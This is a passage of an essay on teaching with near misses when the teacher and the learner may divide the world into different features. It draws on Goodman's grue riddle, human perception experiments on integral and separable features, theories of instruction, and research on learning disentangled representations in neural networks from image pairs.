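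A learner can also avoid the problem of choosing among its axes by drawing a line from the "not done" position to the "done" position and scoring any new position by how far along that line it lies. The difference between the two photographs would then serve as a new feature. Movements at right angles to the line would not change the score, however the camera was turned.

This limits the argument, since the learner doesn't need the teacher's axes in advance. But it does need to share a scale of distance with the teacher. If the robot counted distances along one of its diagonal axes double, "right angles" would mean something different to it. Sliding the mug along the short side of the table would then change its score, even though the owner's two photographs differed only along the long side.

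### Can simplicity choose the vocabulary?

Gail and Ed can each claim that their own vocabulary is better because it is simpler. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue among the unsolved problems for a theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses, since the odd hypothesis that all emeralds are grue becomes the simpler one when grue and bleen are basic terms.

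Scorzato describes a more extreme version of the trick. However many laws a theory has, somebody can define a symbol Ξ so that all the laws together amount to "Ξ = 0". The theory then has a single, very short law. Scorzato adds that no solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman published it in book form.

We could define simplicity more precisely by choosing one computer and measuring the length of the shortest program for each predicate. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, applies this idea to Watanabe's theorem. A "temperature" sets how much more weight short programs get than long ones. At very low temperatures, only the shortest programs matter. As the temperature rises without limit, the weights become equal and all objects are equally similar again. At ordinary temperatures, some pairs of objects are more alike than others, so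 this overcomes Watanabe's result for any learner that uses such a weighting.

But the weighting depends on the computer. One computer might have a short code for G and another a short code for E. The choice of computer is part of the learner's *prior*, meaning how plausible the learner finds each hypothesis before seeing any labelled scenes. A teacher who relies on simplicity therefore relies on the learner having a suitable prior.

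A well-known argument suggests that the choice of machine doesn't matter much. On any two general-purpose computers, the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because each computer can run a program that translates for the other. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains that a learner that updates on evidence will therefore overcome any difference due to the description language after a finite number of steps.

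This answers the worry that people who speak of green and people who speak of grue might disagree forever, but it is less help to someone with only two photographs. "E" and "S and E" both fit every scene Ed has seen, so the labels give him no reason to change his preference between them. The fixed amount can also be enormous. With twenty features, almost any recoding would take about 19 million bits to write down, while labelling every possible scene would supply only about one million. For such a recoding, the guarantee is no help until the teacher has labelled every scene.

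The recoding from G to E fits on one line, however many other features there are. Aaronson similarly suggests that when we compare languages, we look separately at how the length of hypotheses grows with the size of the learning problem. He doesn't think this solves the grue riddle, but it helps distinguish a minor difference in vocabulary from a hopeless mismatch.

Scorzato's own solution adds a condition about measurement. Two versions of a theory may be logically equivalent but not equivalent in practice, because scientists can't necessarily measure the quantities in both. A direct measurement should give a central value with an unbroken margin of error around it, and Ξ may not be measurable in that way. Scorzato therefore proposes comparing the complexity of theories only across versions that preserve what scientists can measure and how precisely.

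That is a good reason for scientists with the same instruments to reject "Ξ = 0", but it is less useful for choosing between a teacher's features and a learner's. The rotated axes pass the test, because an unbroken margin of error stays unbroken when the axes turn. What counts as directly measurable also depends on a learner's senses or sensors, as it did for the person at the bottom of the stairs.

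### Can the world choose it?

Another reply is that some features match real divisions in nature, which philosophers call *natural kinds*. Quine offered an evolutionary explanation of why people might be good at finding them. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that natural selection presumably produced our sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits regularities in nature and makes our expectations reasonably successful. He adds that this sense changes as a person matures, and that science eventually develops its own standards.

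If Quine is right, near misses work between people because teacher and pupil have inherited similar standards, which have been tested against the world over a very long time. Goodman's own answer to his riddle was more social. He pointed to the long record of successful predictions using "green", which "grue" lacks. Either account explains why two people would favour the same predicates, but gives no reason to expect that preference in a learner that lacks the ancestry or the record. The teacher of such a learner still has to find out which predicates it favours.

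Perhaps the best case for Gail's vocabulary is that S and G can change independently. *Counterfactuals and Grue* (Warren, 2021) describes a popular reply to Goodman of this kind. If nobody had observed a particular green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Similarly, if the top had not been resting on the posts, the gap would still have been there, but E would have been false. However, claims about what would have happened also depend on what we hold fixed. Scorzato notes that Goodman regarded the riddle and the problem of such claims as essentially equivalent.

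A learner that can move the blocks has an advantage because it can experiment. Ed would find that pushing the posts together changes E alone, while taking the top off changes both S and E. If he assumed that each action should change only one feature, he would have to replace E with G (or its opposite, "the posts touch"), the only replacement that works. He would still need to know what counts as one action and to expect one action to have one effect. Those assumptions are also part of his prior, but they are much more general than a ready-made feature for gaps, and he could use them in lessons unrelated to arches.

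## Human learners: features that cannot be seen apart, and features learned from contrasts

People seem to have preferred axes for some pairs of features and none for others. Psychologists call two features *separable* if people can attend to one and ignore the other, as they can with a shape's size and colour. Two features are *integral* if people take them in as a single whole. The standard example is a colour's brightness (how light it is) and saturation (how vivid or greyish it is). The psychologist Wendell Garner contributed most to this distinction, in work from around 1970.

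Integral features are a human case of entangled features. A teacher with a paint chart can change a patch's saturation without changing its brightness, but the pupil just sees a different colour. *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) reports a suggestion by the psychologist Roger Shepard about how this affects people's descriptions. If two shapes differ in size and tilt, people will almost always mention both. If two colours differ in hue and saturation, people will name only one difference, calling one of the colours "warmer" or "pinker". Ed similarly counted one difference between the arch and the heap.

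### Sorting coloured chips

In 1970 Garner and Gary Felfoldy timed people as they sorted items into two groups. Each set had four items, which combined two values of one feature with two values of another. Suppose the items are coloured chips, light or dark and vivid or greyish, and the task is to sort them by brightness. There are three versions of the task:

- In the *control* task, only brightness varies. All the chips are equally vivid.
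- In the *redundant* task, saturation varies in step with brightness, so every light chip is vivid and every dark chip is greyish.
- In the *filtering* task, all four combinations occur, and the sorter has to ignore saturation.

If people could attend to brightness alone, they would sort equally fast in all three tasks. Instead, they were faster than in the control task when saturation helped them and slower when they had to ignore it. The same thing happened when they sorted by saturation. Psychologists call the slowing *Garner interference*. Garner and Felfoldy then showed people two chips together, one varying only in brightness and the other only in saturation. Sorting speed no longer differed significantly between the three tasks.

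The control task repeats a single-feature contrast many times, and people easily respond to a change in brightness when nothing else changes. In the filtering task, where saturation varies too, they can still ignore it, but they respond more slowly. The weak thesis requires the learner to do both, so integral features seem to make learning harder but not impossible. The two-chip result also suggests that a teacher can sometimes separate features for a pupil by presenting them in different places, although not with a tomato.

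The slowing might instead occur because the filtering task uses four kinds of chip, while the other tasks use two at a time. Niv, Moran and Algom investigated this and concluded that variation in the irrelevant feature caused the slowing. They found no evidence that uncertainty about which item would come next contributed. The speed-up in the redundant task is harder to interpret because, as Burns explains, a sensible person might use both features whenever both give the answer, even if they could easily tell the features apart.

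People sometimes use a feature that the experimenter did not plan. In 1973, Pomerantz and Garner had people sort pairs of parentheses in which each parenthesis could face either way, giving `((`, `()`, `)(` and `))`. People could not attend to one parenthesis and ignore the other. They were quickest at telling the closed pair, `()`, from another pair, whether the two pairs differed in one parenthesis or both. They had apparently noticed closure, which depends on both parentheses together. A teacher who chose near misses by counting changed parentheses would therefore misjudge how different the pairs looked to these people.

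Interference can also be one-way. In another experiment, listeners could ignore a syllable's consonant while attending to its pitch, but not the reverse. A teacher could therefore let the consonants vary in a lesson about pitch, but would do better to keep the pitch steady in a lesson about consonants.

### How near is a near miss?

Experiments on similarity point to the same division. Psychologists ask people how alike various items are and then try to draw a map on which more similar items lie closer together. If two items differ by Δx on one feature and Δy on the other, there are two common ways to measure how far apart they are:

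- *City-block distance* is |Δx| + |Δy|, the length of a walk along a grid of streets.
- *Euclidean distance* is √(Δx² + Δy²), the length of a straight line.

For two items that are 3 steps apart on one feature and 4 on the other, the city-block distance is 7 and the Euclidean distance is 5.

In 1950 Fred Attneave found that city-block distance fitted people's judgements of parallelograms much better than Euclidean distance did when the parallelograms varied in features such as size and tilt. Warren Torgerson reported in 1958 that Euclidean distance worked well for colour chips that varied in brightness and saturation. These studies used different people and methods, but Ray Hyman and Arnold Well found the same difference in 1967 when they tested one group of people on both kinds of item.

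City-block distance suits separable features because it adds up two differences that the viewer has registered one at a time. Turning the axes, as the robot's camera did with the table, generally changes the city-block distance between two items, so a good city-block fit is evidence that the experimenter has found the viewer's own axes. Euclidean distances stay the same however the axes turn, so a good Euclidean fit doesn't favour any particular axes. *Developmental Trends in Free Classification* (Smith and Kemler, 1977) quotes Garner's conclusion that people do not perceive integral dimensions as dimensions at all, and that the dimensions "exist for the experimenter".

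Suppose a teacher changes one feature by 5 steps. The city-block and straight-line distances are both 5. If the teacher instead changes one feature by 3 steps and the other by 4, a viewer who perceives the features as separable sees a larger change, of 7, while a viewer who perceives them as integral still sees a change of 5. Among changes with the same straight-line length, those along a single axis have the shortest city-block distance. A single-feature contrast is therefore special to the first viewer, who sees it as smaller than the alternatives, while the second sees it as one of many equally small changes of colour.

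Shepard suspected a continuum between the two kinds of feature. The formula (|Δx|ⁿ + |Δy|ⁿ)^(1/n) gives city-block distance when n = 1 and Euclidean distance when n = 2. At n = 1.5, the change of 3 steps on one axis and 4 on the other has a distance of about 5.6, so a change along one axis would still stand out a little.

Robert Melara and colleagues later argued that people have preferred axes even for integral features. *Processing Integral Dimensions* defends the traditional view that people perceive pitch and loudness, or the dimensions of colour, as wholes and only occasionally analyse them. If Melara and colleagues are right, a teacher can rely more on pupils to pick out a single dimension of colour. Even on the traditional view, a pupil can sometimes, with effort, think about brightness alone.

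A teacher may also be mistaken about what people perceive. If two objects have the same mass but different sizes, people consistently say that the larger one feels lighter, even when they know about the illusion. Geoffrey Bingham and colleagues found in 1989 that the relation between size and weight in this illusion matches the one people use when they choose an object to throw as far as possible. They suggested that people are perceiving how well they could throw the object. Whatever the explanation, a teacher who hands a pupil two such objects, meaning to change only their size, also changes how heavy they feel.

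### What young children see together

Smith and Kemler suspected that young children perceive some things as wholes that adults perceive as separate features. They tested 30 children, ten each from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade, averaging about 5 years 8 months, 7 years 11 months and 10 years 11 months old. On each trial, a child saw three shapes that differed in size or brightness, which are separable for adults, and grouped the two that "go together".

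One set might contain a small black shape, a small white shape and a slightly larger light grey one. Children who match shapes on a single feature will put the black and white shapes together, because those two are exactly the same size. Children who go by overall similarity will put the white and light grey shapes together, although those two differ slightly in both size and brightness.

Two kinds of set forced this choice. Excluding the few haphazard answers, kindergarteners matched on a single feature 40% of the time for one kind and 34% for the other. Second graders did so 57% and 50% of the time, and fifth graders 66% and 68%.

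The younger children might simply have been hasty, so in another experiment Smith and Kemler gave 30 children the harder task of sorting four shapes into two pairs. The kindergarteners now took their time, sometimes trying several arrangements, but still mostly grouped the shapes by overall similarity. On some trials, a child produced both kinds of grouping and then said which was better. On these trials, kindergarteners preferred the match on a single feature about a third of the time, while fifth graders preferred it 86% or 71% of the time, depending on the set.

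This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach a five-year-old with near misses. An adult clearly distinguishes a shape that has only grown from one that has grown and become brighter, but Smith and Kemler argue that a change in size alone has no special status for the child. English has no word for getting bigger and brighter together, a direction halfway between the adult's axes of size and brightness. They predict that if it did, kindergarteners would sometimes use the word to explain their groupings, and fifth graders would not.

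The kindergarteners could still talk about size and brightness. When they matched shapes on one feature, 78% of their explanations mentioned that feature or its values. Smith and Kemler favour two explanations. Children may be able to analyse a whole into features if they need to, or they may be able to tell the directions apart without giving two of them priority. The children also did not see everything as a whole. When a set contained only one possible match, in either colour or form, they found it 96% of the time.

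The ages are also uncertain. In a later experiment with squares that varied in size and brightness, most four- and five-year-olds sorted by one feature. Perhaps children can perceive the same shapes either way, and the task affects which way they use.

Adults who perceive several features as a single whole can still learn a rule about one of them, but it is harder. *Accessing Similarity And Dimensional Relations* (1979) compared rules about particular features with rules about overall similarity in two experiments with 56 undergraduates. Rules about particular features were easier to discover when the features were separable, and rules about overall similarity were easier when the features were integral, meaning perceived as a whole. The students also generally tended to look for rules about particular features, which should help a teacher who uses near misses, since the pupil at least expects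 the answer to be a feature.

### Features that learners acquire

If children first perceive size and brightness together and later separate them, something must have changed their feature vocabulary. An obvious candidate is experience of things that differ in only one of the two. This brings back the objection that contrasts can create features. If a contrast could teach only a feature that the learner had already separated, it is hard to see how children would acquire the features adults rely on.

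James and Eleanor Gibson made the classic case for this view in *Perceptual Learning* (1955). They argued that perceptual learning is mostly *differentiation*, in which people come to notice differences that their senses had been picking up all along. They showed people a coil-shaped scribble, then a pack of cards with copies of it and many lookalikes that differed in the number of coils, how stretched they were and which way they faced. People had to pick out the exact copies, then study the original again and repeat the task, without being told whether they were right. Adults soon stopped confusing the lookalikes with the original, while younger children improved more slowly and often still confused some of them at the end.

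At first, people mistook the lookalikes for copies, so some of these differences were features they lacked. They then learned them through repeated comparison, without labels, corrections or explanations, which is good evidence that people can learn features from contrasts alone. But this took several rounds with a whole family of scribbles, and a single pair would have been much less help to someone who could not yet tell the two apart.

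*Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998), a later review with the same title, lists four ways in which perception changes with experience: differentiation, paying more attention to features that matter, developing detectors for particular things one has seen, and fusing several parts into a unit. In near-miss teaching, paying more attention helps the learner use a feature they already have, while differentiation can supply a missing one. Fusing parts can make a near miss harder to use, because the learner may no longer notice which part has changed.

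### What training does to perception

*Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination* (Goldstone, 1994) reports four experiments on the effects of training. *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009) describes a version with 16 squares that combined four sizes with four levels of brightness. Some people learned to sort the squares into two categories by brightness, and others by size. Afterwards they saw two squares at a time, either identical or one step apart, and said whether the squares differed in any way.

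People who had learned to sort by brightness judged brightness more accurately than people who had learned to sort by size or had received no training. The improvement covered the whole range of brightness but was greatest at the boundary between the categories, where four pairs of neighbouring squares are near misses. The two squares in each pair are the same size and adjacent in brightness but have different labels.

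However, the near misses were only part of the training. People also got feedback on their answers over many trials, and they became better at telling apart squares in the same category as well. They could already see size and brightness as different features, so the training sharpened an existing feature rather than creating one.

Goldstone's experiments on brightness and saturation are a tougher test, because these features are integral. People could learn categories in which only one of the two mattered, and they became selectively better at discriminating along the relevant one. Training can therefore begin to separate features that normally come as a whole. But Goldstone also looked for the opposite effect, in which people become less sensitive to a feature that the categories ignore. He found one case of this with separable features and none with integral ones. The second condition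 of the weak thesis, that the learner can ignore whatever else changed, may thus be harder to train than the first. (One case is not much evidence, and people can disregard a difference in their decisions while still being able to see it.)

Labels can also affect judgements without permanently changing perception. Goldstone and Hendrickson describe experiments in which people were quicker to tell two colours apart if their language had different names for them. This advantage disappeared when people did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial one. They were apparently naming the colours as they looked at them. Such naming would help a learner with a near miss only while the right words were available.

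Other experiments come closer to changing the vocabulary itself. The lines in a drawing can often be grouped into parts in several ways, just as one block scene can have several descriptions. Pevtzow and Goldstone (1994), in *Categorization and the parsing of objects*, taught people to categorise drawings by particular groups of line segments, then tested how quickly they could find parts within whole drawings. People were quicker to find the parts that had mattered for the categories. They now divided the drawings differently, although the lines available to them were the same.

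### The same cells in a different order

In *Categorization creates functional features*, Schyns and Rodet (1997) taught people the same categories in different orders. In three experiments, people learned to classify unfamiliar computer-made blobs called "Martian cells". In the simplest design, all the cells in one category contained a shape x, all those in another contained a shape y, and those in a third contained x and y joined together.

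People who learned the x and y categories first tended to see the joined shape as x plus y, while those who learned the third category first tended to see it as one unit. By the end, both groups had learned the same categories, but they described identical cells differently.

Suppose a teacher now separates x from y within a cell and says that the result no longer belongs to the third category. The lesson is easy for someone who learned the joined shape as a unit, because the one feature that defined the category is gone. Someone who learned x and y separately still sees both required shapes. They would have to notice that the shapes no longer touch, and whether shapes touch may not be a feature they have been using.

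Here the contrasts between categories clearly helped to create the features. This supports the objection to the argument, because vocabularies do change, but it offers a teacher limited reassurance. People needed a series of trials to learn the categories, and the order determined what they learned. Everyone had the same labels, but these did not ensure that everyone acquired the same feature. A teacher who wants students to learn a particular feature may have to plan the lessons that come before the near miss, much as Minsky and Papert advised for the arch program.

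Researchers disagree about whether such features are really new. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, question a claim by Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut that people can learn features that do not derive from the ones they already have. The case for the claim is that a fixed vocabulary of large, useful features, such as "handle" or "wing", won't cover every category a person may need to learn. A vocabulary of tiny features, like the dots in an image, can describe anything but doesn't bring out the patterns that matter.

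This dispute has limited importance for a teacher, because the example and the near miss must affect the learner's senses differently whether the learner builds "touching" out of smaller features or acquires it in some other way. No number of near misses will teach people to see an ink mark that shows up only in ultraviolet light. So the objection weakens the argument's requirement but doesn't remove it. The learner doesn't need to have the teacher's feature beforehand, but does need senses that register the difference and a way of forming features that will lead to the one the teacher means.

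### Chicks and speech sounds

Training can take a long time if nobody tells the learner where to look. Poultry farmers need to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching, and people long believed the skill took years of practice. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied it in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). Experts could sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, although the visible differences are tiny.

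Biederman and Shiffrar asked people with no experience of sexing chicks to judge the sex of chicks from 18 photographs of their genitals. These novices did only slightly better than chance. They were then told where to find one small structure and that its shape, bulging or else flat or hollow, indicated the sex. When they judged the photographs again, they did about as well as a sample of experts. Their judgments of individual pictures also agreed much more with the experts' judgments, and the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

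The novices improved because of the verbal pointer. They had already looked at the photographs, and they knew the difference between bulging and flat shapes long before they came to the laboratory, but they did not know that this feature, at that spot, was the one that mattered. Labelled cases can eventually replace the pointer, as they do for experts, but only after a great many chicks. The photographs also left out much of the job, such as handling a live chick and finding the structure.

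This result can look like support for either side. Before the explanation, a pair of photographs, one of each sex, would have meant very little to a novice, as the argument about near misses predicts, but a few sentences made the same pair useful. The explanation worked because the teacher and the novices shared a language and many features, including the shapes it mentioned.

When people learn speech sounds, the circumstances of a contrast can matter as well as its content. Adults are generally better at telling two sounds apart if their language distinguishes them. Infants tend to lose the ability to hear some distinctions that their native language does not use, but exposure to a language that does use them can help preserve it. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that this exposure worked when the speaker was in the room with the infant but not when the speaker was on a recorded video. If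 the contrast between the sounds had been enough, the recording should have helped too.

### Two theories of instruction

Teachers have developed their own accounts of why contrasts work, including Siegfried Engelmann and Douglas Carnine's *Theory of Instruction* (1982), the basis for a method called Direct Instruction. The teacher uses near misses to show where a concept ends. For instance, a teacher could hold a block just over the edge of a table and say "over", then move it slightly to one side and say "not over". Giving very different cases the same label shows how far the concept extends.

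Engelmann and Carnine explicitly assume that learners can pick up any quality that examples demonstrate, and that they generalise to new cases that have the same quality. Under the first assumption, the learner already has every feature the teacher might want, or can at least form it. If that is true, a failed lesson must be due to ambiguous examples, so the theory concentrates on removing rival features.

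*What Direct Instruction is*, a summary of the book posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the order of the cases can create a rival feature. When examples and non-examples alternate, a learner may conclude that the concept applies to every other object. The writer had also taught calculus students who became confused when a problem used *t* instead of *x*, presumably because their earlier examples had always used *x*.

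Engelmann and Carnine call a sequence of examples *faultless communication* if only one rule fits all of it. The gavagai and grue puzzles show that no finite sequence can rule out every other conceivable rule. According to the LessWrong summary, the theory is more modest in practice and has teachers follow the examples with tests that should reveal which wrong rule a learner has adopted, or whether the learner lacks the background to find the right one. These tests are a sensible way to discover a mismatch in vocabulary, but they rely on the teacher having thought of the wrong rule in advance.

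The method makes a very large assumption about which qualities the learner can pick up. The summary's author suggests that it would be ideal for teaching an artificial intelligence because it assumes little about what will be obvious to the learner, but that is true only of facts and explanations.

The Swedish educational researcher Ference Marton did not make that assumption. According to his *variation theory*, set out at length in *Necessary Conditions of Learning* (2015), people can discern a feature only if they have experienced it varying. Someone who had seen only green things could not learn what "green" meant from more of them, because nothing would distinguish being green from being coloured or visible. The teacher should therefore vary the intended feature while keeping the rest constant. Afterwards the teacher can keep it constant and vary other features, then vary several at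 once.

Teachers from the two schools might give almost the same lesson, but they would respond differently if it failed. A follower of Engelmann and Carnine would look for another rule that fits the examples, while a follower of Marton would ask whether the pupil had ever experienced the relevant feature as something that could change. Marton's question is closer to the problem of missing features, and his variation theory is probably the best statement within education of the idea that contrasts create features.

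As its title suggests, however, Marton's book is about necessary conditions. People may need variation to notice a feature, but variation may not be enough to make them notice it. In Garner and Felfoldy's control task, brightness varied while saturation stayed the same, as Marton would recommend. People sorted the chips successfully, so they could use the contrast. But brightness and saturation still interfered with each other when both varied, so people had not fully separated the two features.

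Controlled variation seems to help at the start. In one experiment on category learning, children could not find the relevant features when conspicuous irrelevant ones varied independently of them, but succeeded when the experimenters removed these. This is a reason to begin with near misses. It also means that a child who succeeds with near misses may not recognise the feature in a busier scene, so a teacher needs to test that separately.

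### Teachers with a different arrangement

Sucholutsky and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction in an experiment with 480 people, using a method called GRADE. What they did to a grid of items was roughly like shuffling the descriptions of the eight block scenes.

Some participants saw a grid of 36 blank cells, where position was the only feature. Others saw 49 stick-figure dinosaurs that varied in nine features, such as neck length and body length. The researchers arranged the dinosaurs by two combinations of those features. The categories formed either blocks in the four quarters of the grid or vertical columns. Two kinds of item, two kinds of category and six levels of alignment made 24 conditions, with 20 people in each.

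The machine teacher revealed the label of one item from each category, and the student guessed the rest. The teacher chose an item near the centre of the category on its own grid, assuming that the student would give each unlabelled item the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour. This was a good choice if the student's grid matched the teacher's, but on a different grid the item could be at the edge of the category, and its label, though true, could mislead the student about the item's neighbours.

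Students generally did better when the alignment was higher. The researchers also found that a faultless but poorly aligned teacher did about as well as an error-prone but better aligned one, although no participant had a teacher who made mistakes. They simulated the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and rescoring the students' guesses. Their result is a reasonable estimate of how much misalignment lowers scores, but a student who noticed that a real teacher was unreliable might behave differently.

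The results were also weaker when the categories were columns. With blank cells, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 and could easily have been due to chance, while with dinosaurs it was 0.86. Many people did not seem to expect columns, and several filled in the grid with other regular patterns. Although they had the right positions to work with, they were wrong about what a category would look like, as Gail was when she assumed that E was a conjunction.

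Misalignment might harm a near miss more than the labelled examples in GRADE, because a near miss depends on one exact difference, while an example near the middle of a category can shift slightly and still be useful. The lesson was also too short to test whether students would have adapted. Each student got one set of labels and no feedback, whereas Goldstone's learners had many trials to change how they saw the squares.

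In a computer simulation, Sucholutsky and colleagues also let the teacher adapt. This teacher used the student's grid to test different sets of examples on a simulated student, and kept the set that worked best. With a single student, this was equivalent to having a perfectly aligned teacher. Like the teacher of a colour-blind student, this one only had to know how the student saw things. As classes of students with different arrangements got larger, average accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, because the teacher had to choose one set of examples for everybody.

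## Image pairs that teach a network which features to separate

People bring years of seeing to any lesson, so experiments on them can't show what contrasts would do for a learner that starts with no features in common with its teacher. A neural network with random starting weights is much closer to such a learner. Researchers give the network images generated by varying a few *factors*, such as an object's shape, colour and position, and want it to recover those factors without labels. It succeeds if it learns a *disentangled representation*, in which each factor has its own coordinate, so that two images differing only in the object's colour differ in only one coordinate.

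### What single images leave open

In the standard setup, several factors vary independently and a fixed process turns each set of values into an image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that single unlabelled images can't reveal the factors to a network that assumes nothing more about this process. If there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many other sets of factors that would produce the same images equally often. The proof constructs them with this formula:

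f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A·h(g(u))))

u is the list of factor values behind an image. The function g replaces each value with its percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and h converts each percentile to the matching point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A is a rotation or reflection that makes every new number depend on all the old ones. Then h⁻¹ and g⁻¹ undo the first two steps.

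A plain rotation, like that of the robot's camera axes, could be detectable from the shape of the data. If mugs are spread evenly over a square table, for example, their rotated coordinates fill a diamond. But independent bell-curve values form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so the new factors are exactly as independent and as evenly spread as the old ones.

Suppose a mug starts in the middle of a table, at 0.5 on both axes, and its owner slides it along one axis to 0.84. Converting these coordinates to positions on a bell curve turns the slide into a move from (0, 0) to about (1, 0). Rotating the end point by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back to the original scale gives (0.76, 0.76). The new description shows two factors changing although the owner changed only one, yet both descriptions fit every image the network could ever see.

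A network might still succeed if it had suitable assumptions built in. To test whether existing methods had them, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven collections of images and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and main setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Two networks with the same design, trained on the same images, could therefore learn quite different vocabularies, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the better one without labels.

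*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes assumptions under which single images are enough. Every combination of factor values must be possible, and the changes in the image due to one factor must be at right angles to those due to another. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns arbitrary processes, but it assumes a good deal about how the factors show up in images. Whether two changes are at right angles also depends on how the learner measures distance, as it did on the robot's table.

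### Adding a second image

Pairs of images can supply information that single images lack. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs in which k of the factors get new random values in the second image and the others stay the same. Nobody tells the network which factors changed. They proved that any model of the required kind that reproduces the distribution of pairs must give each factor its own coordinate. The coordinates can come in any order, and each can stretch or reverse its factor's scale, so brightness might run from light to dark instead of dark to light.

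Suppose there are three factors and one changes in each pair. The network looks for a description in which two coordinates stay the same within each pair. If two of its coordinates mix colour with position, both will move when only the colour changes, and the description fails. The same expectation would have led Ed to replace E with G.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The factors are continuous and independent, and a factor that changes draws its new value from the same distribution as before.
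- The process that turns factors into images is smooth and smoothly reversible, so each image contains full information about every factor.
- The same number of factors changes in every pair, and the network knows that number.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs will have that factor, and no other, among the ones that stayed the same in both.
- The network has unlimited data and matches its distribution exactly.

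Taken literally, the condition about two pairs rules out near misses when there are more than three factors. If each pair changes one of ten factors, any two pairs have at least eight unchanged factors in common. But the reasoning extends to more pairs, because a coordinate that stays constant in nine kinds of pair, one for each of the other factors, can depend only on the tenth. So near misses can work as long as every factor changes in some of the pairs.

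Real data never meet all these conditions, so Locatello and colleagues also designed a practical method that works without specifying how many factors changed. The network encodes both images and compares the two encodings coordinate by coordinate. It treats a coordinate as unchanged if the difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences for that pair. It then replaces the two values of each unchanged coordinate with their average and has to redraw both images from the result. If a coordinate mixed a changed factor with an unchanged one, averaging would lose information and make the redrawn images less accurate.

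They compared this with the six methods that use single images. The number of factors that changed varied randomly between pairs. The table shows median scores on a measure that reaches 100% when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor.

| Images | Best method with single images | Method with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple flat shapes (dSprites) | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| Small objects under varying light (SmallNORB) | 32.7% | 33.8% |
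| Cars (Cars3D) | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Coloured objects in a room (Shapes3D) | 70.9% | 94.6% |
| A real robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.7% | 40.1% |

Pairs clearly helped on four of the five collections, though the features came close to full separation only on the coloured objects. The method generally worked best when just one factor changed in each pair, and its advantage shrank as more factors changed. This is good evidence that near misses can teach features, since the pairs had no labels and the network began with no features.

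An older method, which requires someone to label the factors that changed in each pair, did better than the new one when exactly one factor changed and was labeled. It got worse when the label covered only one of several changes. A teacher who wrongly believes that a pair differs in only one respect can therefore do more harm by explaining the pair than by showing it without comment.

The separated features were also useful for later learning tasks. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on images in which some irrelevant factor never varied, such as a set containing only red objects, and tested them on images where that factor took other values. The classifiers tended to be more accurate when the network separated the factors better. The 2018 study had found no reliable evidence that separated features reduced the number of examples needed for later learning, but in 2020 such features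 did help with a visual reasoning puzzle when examples were scarce.

Each network trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64, so it processed millions of pairs, far more than a person would be willing to photograph. The researchers could supply them because the image collections recorded every image's factor values, so a program could look up a picture that differed in any chosen factors.

### Consistent and restricted features

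*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) separates disentanglement into two properties, and a network can learn one without the other. A learned feature has *consistency* with a factor if it stays the same whenever the factor does, whatever else changes. It has *restrictiveness* if changing that factor alone leaves the network's other features unchanged. Restrictiveness makes a near miss a single difference for the learner, and consistency lets the learner recognise the same feature in a different scene.

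Suppose pictures of a mug vary in two factors, its hue (an angle on the colour wheel) and the direction of its handle. The teacher supplies pairs that match in hue but have unrelated handle directions. The network learns two features: u, which is the hue, and v, which is the hue plus the handle direction, minus 360° if the sum exceeds 360°.

| Picture | Hue | Handle | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
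| Original | 90° | 30° | 90° | 120° |
| Handle turned | 90° | 200° | 90° | 290° |
| Hue changed | 150° | 30° | 150° | 180° |

A typical pair from this teacher is the original and the picture with the turned handle. Between the two pictures, u stays the same and v changes, as they should, so u is consistent with hue. If handles point in every direction equally often, v is also spread evenly around the circle, so no number of these pairs would lead the network to replace v. But when the teacher changes only the hue, both u and v change, so u is not restricted to hue. The feature v mixes two factors, much as Ed's E did.

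Pairs that match in handle direction but differ in hue would solve the problem. Both u and v change within each pair, so the network would need a second feature that depends only on the handle.

With more than two factors, a *share pair*, in which only one factor stays the same, differs from a *change pair*, in which only one factor changes. Shu and colleagues prove that share pairs for a factor guarantee consistency and change pairs guarantee restrictiveness, provided the network matches the distribution of pairs. Near misses are change pairs. If a teacher supplies them only for colour, changing the colour won't affect the network's other features, but its colour feature may still respond to the lighting. Supplying change pairs for every factor gives all the features both properties, as does supplying share pairs for every factor.

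A teacher who can't change a factor by itself can combine two sets of pairs. If size and colour change together in one set, and colour and position change together in the other, the two sets jointly guarantee restrictiveness for colour. Shu and colleagues tested six such combinations, and five turned out as predicted. They traced the exception to the network's sensitivity to one training setting.

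In practice, networks often acquire both consistency and restrictiveness when the pairs guarantee only one. Across 864 models, each trained for consistency or restrictiveness on particular factors, the two properties were strongly correlated. The pairs can't explain this, so it must come from how the networks learn. Shu and colleagues think this correlation has misled other researchers into believing that share pairs are enough. They also found exceptions among models trained on single images. In one model, each value of a coordinate produced the same object colour every time, but changing the value could also change the type of object. In another, changing the coordinate affected only the colour, but the same value produced different colours in different scenes.

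A teacher can also use pairs to test for these failures. To measure consistency or restrictiveness, the teacher only needs to show the network the right kind of pairs and see which of its numbers change.

### How many kinds of change are needed

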